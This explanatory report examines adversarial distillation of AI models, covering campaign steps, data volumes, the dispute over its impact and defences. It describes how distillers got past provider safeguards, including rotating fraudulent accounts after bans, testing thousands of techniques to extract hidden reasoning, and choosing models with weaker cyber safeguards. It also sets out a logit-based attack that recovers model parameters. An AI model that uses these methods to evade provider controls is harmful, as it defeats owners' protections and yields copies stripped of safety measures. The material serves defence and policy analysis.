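# Defences against distillation of AI models: model controls, traffic detection and verified access

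## How a distillation campaign runs, from first account to trained copy

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and its developer avoids much of the computing and research that went into the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites the usual reference for the idea, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Large AI developers now routinely distil their own models to make faster and cheaper versions for their customers.

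A company can also distil a model that belongs to someone else, without needing the model's parameters. It opens accounts, sends prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model on them. This is called adversarial distillation when it is done without the owner's permission, and it usually breaks the terms of use. The party that does it is the distiller. A campaign is the distiller's organised effort to collect outputs from a model, often through many accounts at once. The provider is the company that serves the model to users, which may be the developer or a cloud company. Providers measure campaigns in exchanges, each of which is one prompt and its answer.

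### How the student learns

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Hinton's version of distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A developer that distils its own model can do this, because it runs the teacher on its own machines. An outsider normally gets only the text, and so turns to supervised fine-tuning: the further training of an existing model on prompts paired with the answers it ought to give. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, fine-tuning adjusts the student so as to make this sum smaller:

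−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answer. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new prompts more like the teacher would.

*DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences, describes a laboratory version of the procedure. The researchers store the teacher's answers to 10,000 training prompts and apply the defence under test to each answer, for example by paraphrasing it or removing the reasoning. They then fine-tune the student on the results with LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A real campaign follows the same basic steps but puts considerable effort into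 concealment, which the experiment, with its single caller, does not need.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Distillers value the trace because the answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little. The trace shows which approach the teacher tried first, where it found a mistake and how it recovered, and fine-tuning can teach the student to produce similar traces. Providers of reasoning models therefore usually hide the full trace or show users only a summary.

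*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that harvested outputs can also feed reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A program can grade a sum or code that has to pass tests, but it can't easily grade work like a legal memo, so developers often use another model, called a reward model. A distiller can use the teacher as that grader. The student writes, say, eight versions of the memo, and the distiller sends them all to the teacher with a rubric (a list of marking criteria), then trains the student towards the versions with the best marks. The teacher never writes a memo and may return only a few numbers, but the student still learns from its judgement of what makes a good one.

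### Authorised and adversarial distillation

Authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same training, and differ in whether the teacher's owner has given permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recognises two authorised kinds, distillation within a single company and distillation of an open model whose licence allows it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is a vocal accuser of distillers, practises the first kind. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, acknowledged in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* that the company has seen improvements from distilling its own models.

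Definitions of prohibited distillation vary in breadth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report dated 10 September 2026, reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers might breach the terms of use but still fall outside that definition. The Forum's description has no size threshold.

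Nearly all the public accusations target Chinese companies, but they are not the only ones to have trained on a rival's outputs. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against the company, to using its output to train models at his own firm, xAI.

Developers give commercial and safety reasons for objecting to distillation. A rival that skips the research can sell a similar product for less. Both Anthropic and the Forum argue that a student model acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, so a copy of a model trained to refuse help with weapons or hacking can provide that help.

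### The seven steps

A campaign breaks down into seven steps:

1. Obtain accounts.
2. Spread the traffic over accounts and routes.
3. Write the prompts.
4. Collect the outputs.
5. Clean and check the data.
6. Train the student.
7. Replace banned accounts and move to newer models.

In practice, the steps don't follow a strict order. A distiller is usually collecting model outputs, cleaning them and replacing accounts at the same time, and the seventh step leads back to the first.

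Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest picture of such operations. On 23 February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three targeted agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to complete a task in many stages, or the reasoning and coding that support it.

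| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Basis of Anthropic's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe answers to political questions | request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
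| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding; tool use and orchestration | request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's attributions largely on trust, because it has published no logs and competes with the companies it accuses. It says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

A distiller first needs accounts, because Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February Anthropic said that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. Its September report adds false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. (An API, or application programming interface, lets software send prompts to a model. The key identifies the paying customer,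 which may be an innocent company if the key is stolen.) Distillers seldom do this work alone. Many buy access to blocked models from unauthorised resellers, and a distiller can skip the early steps by buying finished transcripts. According to Anthropic, the training data of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, included other people's conversations with Claude, which intermediaries had logged and sold.

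The distiller then divides the traffic among the accounts. One proxy network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, over several access routes, which made it harder to recognise them as one operation. DeepSeek was less careful, and its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing, which suggests that software was balancing the load between them.

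Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, a total that one busy programmer could reach. But the volume per account varies widely. In a later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, or roughly one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night. In a ten-day episode described in the same September report, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

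The individual prompts can look ordinary. Anthropic's sample prompt from February instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. It was significant because variants of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* distinguishes a distiller's data budget (the number of distinct prompts it has) from its query budget (the number of calls it can make). A distiller with few prompts and many calls can ask the same thing repeatedly and keep the best answers.

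By the summer of 2026, some distillers were using real users' prompts instead of writing their own. Anthropic reported that Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude. Prompts from real users vary as ordinary traffic does, so they largely lack the repetition that gave away the February campaigns. Anthropic also found private customer information in the relayed requests, including names, email addresses, company data and live passwords.

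The simplest way to collect outputs is to save each answer with its prompt. Collection is harder when the distiller wants reasoning that the provider withholds. One company tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each using a different technique for extracting this reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that had worked. To copy agentic skills, the distiller saves sequences of actions: which tool the model called, what the tool returned and what the model did next. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which simulates distillation campaigns to study defences, classifies this as a structurally distinct variant called "orchestration distillation", which is expected to involve long chains of tool calls and very little variety in the queries.

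Distillers have to remove refusals, errors and formatting debris from raw transcripts before training, and the teacher model can help with this too. Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, passed 770,609 exchanges through its cleaning software in ten days of June 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same period, most of them used to clean material that Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude judge outputs and filter training data. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programmers' working environments from old transcripts so that a student model could practise in them. US agencies report that distillers also run quality tests to find out whether a provider has begun to tamper with its answers.

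The distiller trains the student on its own computers, where the provider normally sees nothing, so evidence about this step is usually indirect. The size of the benefit is also disputed. Anthropic states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic could see more of SenseTime's training because SenseTime used Claude to write the training pipeline and to launch and monitor the runs. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data generation to launch.

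MiniMax is also the standard example of the last step. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Bans also have only a brief effect. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts and relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competing distillers rent from the same suppliers.

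Distillers sometimes choose a model for its weaker safeguards rather than its strength. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, which was then Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

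The distillation volumes that providers can see have grown since February. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million by Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times the DeepSeek total in the February disclosure. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported in the summer an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba figures cannot be added together because their periods overlap. Anthropic strengthened its detection software during the year, which may explain part of the apparent growth.

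### What distillers collect

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the methods of adversarial distillation into five types. Three of them concern reasoning traces:

- In chain-of-thought exfiltration, the distiller sets difficult problems and has the teacher write out its reasoning, which yields sets of prompt, answer and trace.
- In chain-of-thought critiquing, the distiller supplies a trace, perhaps one that the student wrote, and has the teacher criticise and improve it. The corrections give away how the teacher structures a solution.
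- In chain-of-thought autograding, the distiller has the teacher mark an answer and explain the mark in full, including its criteria and the way it weighs them.

The other two types are broader. In the simpler one, synthetic data generation, the distiller sends chosen prompts to the teacher and uses the prompts and answers as a training set. In the Forum's fifth type, prompt generation for reinforcement learning, the distiller gives the same prompts to teacher and student and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. The student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's. Anthropic uses a similar label for a simpler method, in which Claude is used to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for a student to practise on.

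DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure covered several of these types despite its small size. Some prompts gave Claude a completed response and had it imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that led to the original answer, but it can still serve as training data. Other prompts used Claude as a grader with a rubric. DeepSeek seems to have wanted the score itself, as a reward for reinforcement learning, whereas the Forum's description of autograding stresses the explanation that comes with the score. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions, which falls under synthetic data. Anthropic believes DeepSeek wanted the rewrites to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

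The Forum lists the targets as mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, image and other media processing, and general reasoning. The campaigns Anthropic has described focus heavily on agentic coding. But general reasoning may matter more for safety. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. A provider that guarded only its biology answers could therefore leave much of the risk in place.

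Every method on the Forum's list also has innocent uses, as the Forum stresses. Teachers want to see the working, researchers often have models grade other models, and companies generate synthetic data for purposes unrelated to copying. A single exchange therefore rarely proves distillation.

### Whom the US agencies accuse

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. They also allege that distillation is the core of how these six companies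 develop models. Two days later, Anthropic published a list of seven companies that adds Xiaomi and SenseTime and omits StepFun.

The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o for its Kimi K2 model and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. They accuse Alibaba of using Claude models and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service dialogue, and StepFun of taking coding and agentic skills from several Claude and GPT models for Step 4. MiniMax allegedly drew on Claude and Gemini for its M2 model and tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for use in reasoning.

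The US agencies are cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly distinguishes awareness from direction, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer even the awareness and present no direct evidence of state coordination. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the whole advisory as an attack on the country's AI development. The advisory is also not wholly independent of the companies' own claims, since it draws on industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and includes the 24-hour switch by MiniMax.

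In their passage on DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve American models from which the company allegedly drew data, between late 2024 and mid-2025, to train its R1 and V3 models. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available when V3 first came out in December 2024 or when R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7 did not appear until February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 until May, Grok 4 until July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 until August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September.

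The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek's API change log records V3.1 on 21 August 2025, V3.1-Terminus on 22 September and V3.2-Exp on 29 September, and it mentions an R1 version numbered 0528. That reading makes part of the list plausible but conflicts with the agencies' own time frame, since the three newest models on the list came out after mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a poor fit even then, because it became available on the same day as V3.2-Exp.

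The error affects one of the advisory's most quoted claims, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Distillation may well have contributed to that model, but most of the listed sources cannot have. Moonshot's list oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open model under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs would normally count as authorised under the Forum's definition. The advisory is therefore better evidence that US agencies regard these companies as distillers than of which models were used to train which.

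### Three layers of defence

Defences against a campaign have three layers. Model controls limit or alter what the model and its interface return. Traffic detection looks for signs of extraction in prompts, volumes, timing and coordination between accounts. Verified access establishes who is behind an account and which accounts are linked.

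## How much output a copier needs and how much it gains

Closing a distiller's account doesn't recover the answers the provider has already sent, so any defence has to take effect before the distiller has collected enough to train on. A few thousand answers can be enough to change how a student model responds, but training a general reasoning model takes several hundred thousand. A distiller that uses the teacher as a grader needs access to it throughout the student's training.

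### From exchanges to training data

Providers count exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who worked on its open Olmo models, roughly converted one to the other in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* by assuming that each exchange in Anthropic's February disclosure held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all of the 16 million exchanges, would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert did not measure the length of the exchanges, so the total could be well off.

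DeepSeek's R1 gives a sense of what such a quantity is worth. DeepSeek first taught a model to reason by reinforcement learning and had it write about 600,000 worked examples. It added 200,000 examples from the earlier training of V3, then fine-tuned the V3 base model on the whole set. The research group Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, assumes an average of 8,000 tokens per example, which makes 6.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek produced this data with its own models, so the figure indicates how much a strong reasoning model needs and says nothing about copying. At Lambert's two lengths, a set of that size would take:

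6.4 billion ÷ 25,000 = 256,000 exchanges

6.4 billion ÷ 10,000 = 640,000 exchanges

That is roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the 16 million. It would average 11 to 27 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure. Alibaba's later campaign, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would have reached the same amount in two to five hours.

The number of exchanges a distiller needs depends on the assumptions. Epoch AI's later essay, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), puts R1's examples at about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all, which lowers the number needed to between 160,000 and 400,000. But a long exchange may yield only one training example. In that case, a distiller would need 800,000 exchanges, about 5 per cent of the total, plus more to replace those it discards in cleaning.

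Open training sets show a similar pattern. The first three rows below come from *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's online course on the later stages of model training.

| Training set | Examples | Tokens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | about 800,000 | 4 to 6.4 billion |

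Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 contain similar numbers of examples, but OpenThoughts 3 has twenty times as many tokens because it consists of long reasoning traces. A distiller that can see the traces therefore gains far more from each exchange than one that sees only short answers.

Such sets are small because the model being fine-tuned has already learned a great deal in pre-training, the long first phase in which it is trained to predict ordinary text. V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and R1's fine-tuning set was about 0.04 per cent of that. A distiller still has to pre-train a base model or start from someone else's open one.

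The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, overstates the comparison in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It says that the tokens taken in the February campaigns, even divided among the three companies, exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. An equal division gives each company 8 to 21 times R1's set, or about one order of magnitude. The actual division was also very unequal. At Lambert's lengths, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion for R1's set.

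### Small sets for narrow skills

A distiller with a narrower aim needs much less output. LIMA, an early demonstration, was fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and it outperformed models trained on larger but lower-quality datasets. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) cites LIMA as a reason to expect distillation to work with little data, and reports an attempt to distil OpenAI's o1 family of reasoning models.

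For mathematics, the researchers used tens of thousands of reasoning chains. OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's reasoning, so they had the smaller o1-mini expand the summaries into something closer to the full text. They first trained a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to write long, detailed solutions, then fine-tuned it on these chains. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

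The team advertised this as surpassing o1-preview, but the margin was one problem. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the teacher, o1-mini, was much better than o1-preview at these problems, so the result does not show a student overtaking its teacher.

In November 2026, Reuters reported on a smaller experiment from the same paper, as part of an investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. NDTV published the investigation as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The Shanghai researchers picked about 5,000 o1 answers that contained reflection and self-correction, translated them into Chinese with another OpenAI model, and fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. All the examples were mathematical, but the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on other tasks.

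The student's scores on two tests of general question-answering rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2, and it became slightly less likely to agree with users' mistakes. But its score on a Chinese test of factual accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and its average safety score fell from 94.3 to 93.0 per cent. Training on a few thousand answers seems to have made the student's reasoning more careful without adding to its knowledge.

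This experiment shows that a distiller can noticeably change a student's behaviour with one-thirtieth of the exchanges in DeepSeek's February campaign, the smallest of the three. A provider that looks only for industrial volumes would probably miss a collection of that size. The experiment can't show how few answers would suffice for mathematics, because the team's mathematics result used the larger set.

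### Why grading needs continuing access

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the distiller can use the output of one expensive query repeatedly. This is true of fine-tuning data, which can be stored, reused and combined with other material. If the provider bans the accounts halfway through, the distiller can still use the data it has already collected.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student learns from its own attempts. After each round of training it writes new answers, which need new scores. Scores for earlier answers are of limited use because the student has changed and makes different mistakes. A distiller that relies on the teacher for scores therefore has to keep querying the teacher throughout the run.

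Using a model to grade every attempt in a reinforcement-learning run can take hundreds of millions of calls. Epoch AI's reconstruction of R1's main run has about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at each question, or 65,536 attempts per step and about 524 million in total. The batch size comes from DeepSeek's earlier work and may be twice too high. Even at half that total, grading every attempt with Claude would have taken more exchanges than Anthropic has attributed to any company. DeepSeek's February total of 150,000 exchanges would have covered little more than two steps. DeepSeek needed little of this grading because it used automatic checks for mathematics and code.

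This fits Lambert's view that DeepSeek was probably not using Claude as a live grader for a large training run. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he suggests that the company was running a small experiment or collecting data to start off a model of its own. If DeepSeek trained its own reward model on Claude's scores, it could grade as many attempts as it liked without Claude. But the reward model may become less reliable as the student model's answers grow less like the examples it was trained on, and DeepSeek would then need more scores from Claude.

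A distiller that has the teacher write practice tasks can store them and keep using them after losing access. Cutting off access therefore does the most damage to a distiller that needs live grading, especially for long or open-ended work that no program can check.

### Measured gains

Epoch AI looked at what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. Their scores on AIME, the MATH benchmark and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were as follows:

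| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the students are smaller than the column suggests.)

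The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA and AIME. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A distiller could easily exaggerate its progress by reporting only the benchmarks where distillation works best.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective for building broad ability. It cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of its training. It also cites OpenAI's "mini" models. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only about 56 per cent of comparisons, but mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

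Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a gap of that size considerably but not close it. In all these experiments, developers distilled their own or open models, with full access and no need to hide. A distiller who uses fraudulent accounts and sees only part of the model's reasoning would probably do worse.

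### The dispute over importance

US agencies claim a much larger effect than these measurements show. The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

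Other American officials and experts are more restrained. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memorandum that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling distillation only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation but thought it unlikely to be the primary factor in that progress.

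CNAS explains why nobody can directly measure how much Chinese models gain from distillation. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the baseline model nor the company's own training data, and the distilled data is spread across several American providers' records. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might soon be out of date because distillers keep changing their methods.

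Comparing finished models reveals little about how much a copier gains from distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to copy, but Chinese companies may instead have focused their scarce computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

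CNAS nevertheless concludes that the benefit is large, arguing that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not paying off. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe a reliance on shortcuts, and the relative weakness of China's industry for expert-written training data. This is reasonable evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the gain is large, because a company would also distil for a modest gain if access were cheap enough. Lambert points out that API access is a way to buy computing power without buying chips, and that evading an API ban is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

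Lambert thinks the amount of output Moonshot and MiniMax took could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' success. Outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, and the best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model. He thinks distillation helps most when a company enters an unfamiliar field and needs a first set of good examples. After that, the company still has to do a great deal of its own filtering and reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Lambert has an interest here too, since he uses distillation to build open models.

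The US agencies allege that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect because the two models' timing was too close. Moonshot's training records could settle the disagreement, but they are not public.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Bahrad Sokhansanj, 2026) added to the sceptics' case in July by pointing out that DeepSeek had taken far less from Claude than its two rivals and yet had one of China's most powerful models. But Anthropic's September report counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July, so the premise no longer holds. DeepSeek's earlier success is still some evidence for the sceptics, although the February figure covered only what Anthropic had detected on its own service.

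This evidence fits Toner's position better than the agencies'. Distillation can save a lot of compute and quickly improve a model's weak areas, but the available measurements do not show that it is the main source of Chinese progress.

### Chinese and other objections

Chinese officials have responded differently in public and in private. In April, the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In July, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

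The Chinese government openly encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry. Eight government agencies endorsed it in a manufacturing policy published in January 2026, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted techniques that reduce the need for computing power. Reuters found no instruction to copy American models in these documents. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output, which suggests they see a legal or political risk.

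Critics outside China object that American companies also trained their models on material they did not own. When OpenAI first suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models, Lutz Finger, a technology investor and Cornell lecturer, called the complaint "ironic — or even hypocritical" in WTOP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). He argued that training ChatGPT on newspaper articles had also violated the publishers' terms. Anthropic drew the same criticism in February 2026 because of its own disputes with authors and Reddit, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026).

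The objection weakens the companies' claim to own what their models write, but it doesn't change how much a distiller gains or excuse the use of stolen cards and false identities. Sokhansanj supports action against fraudulent access but opposes new property rights in model outputs, partly because they would let leading companies learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them.

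### Whether tighter defences have slowed anyone

Anthropic has published the clearest late-2026 figures on the effect of stronger defences. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company announced on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. If so, Anthropic has reduced the supply of what Lambert considers the most useful material for fine-tuning. It also sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of an operation, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At its fastest, Alibaba's campaign would have needed about two hours to collect an R1-sized set.

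KultureGeek rightly cautions that Anthropic measured only its own platform and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Even a large percentage cut can also leave distillers with a useful amount of output. Using Lambert's figures for the length of an exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 to 38 billion tokens, several times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers only reasoning tokens, while Lambert's covers everything in the exchange.

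No published evidence yet shows that a rival's models have improved more slowly as a result. Any such effect would take time to appear, because distillers can keep training on data they collected before October. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can freely distil from a model already trained on the outputs of American models, and no American provider would see that traffic.

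## Limiting what the interface reveals

The fall Anthropic announced in October was in reasoning tokens, which are only one of the things an API can return with an answer. An API can also return the probability of each token, let the customer write the opening of the reply, or accept settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* treats each of these channels as a separate design choice, and warns that a defence that works with one combination may fail when the provider changes just one of them. Closing a channel is the simplest model control because the provider doesn't have to identify distillers, but honest customers lose the channel too.

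### Token probabilities

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. A student that sees only text learns which token the teacher chose, but the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. For example, after "The bridge is made of", the teacher might give "steel" a probability of 60 per cent, "iron" 25 and "stone" 10. A distiller with access only to text would have to repeat the prompt many times to estimate those figures.

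Early APIs commonly returned token probabilities, at least for the few most likely tokens, and developers used them to judge how sure a model was of its answer. Providers later restricted them largely because of a different threat, the theft of a model's parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the probabilities could reveal some of these parameters, which distillation never obtains.

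Their attack exploited the shape of the model's last layer. For a prompt p, the rest of the model produces a list of h numbers, g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary size l is much larger than h. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so each list of logits has 32,000 entries but is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. In the same way, a dot on a sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet. Once someone has collected the logits for h different prompts, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones, so they can find h by counting the lists they collected before this happened.

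Carlini and colleagues put the logits for many random prompts into one large table and applied singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the h-th direction, though rounding errors keep them from reaching exactly zero. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model in which h is 2,048, the number of sizeable directions grew with each query up to 2,048 and then stopped. The same calculation also yields the last layer's weights, W, but only in the form W · G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. Further queries can't remove G entirely, because the rest of the model could contain a transformation that cancels it out, leaving the outputs identical.

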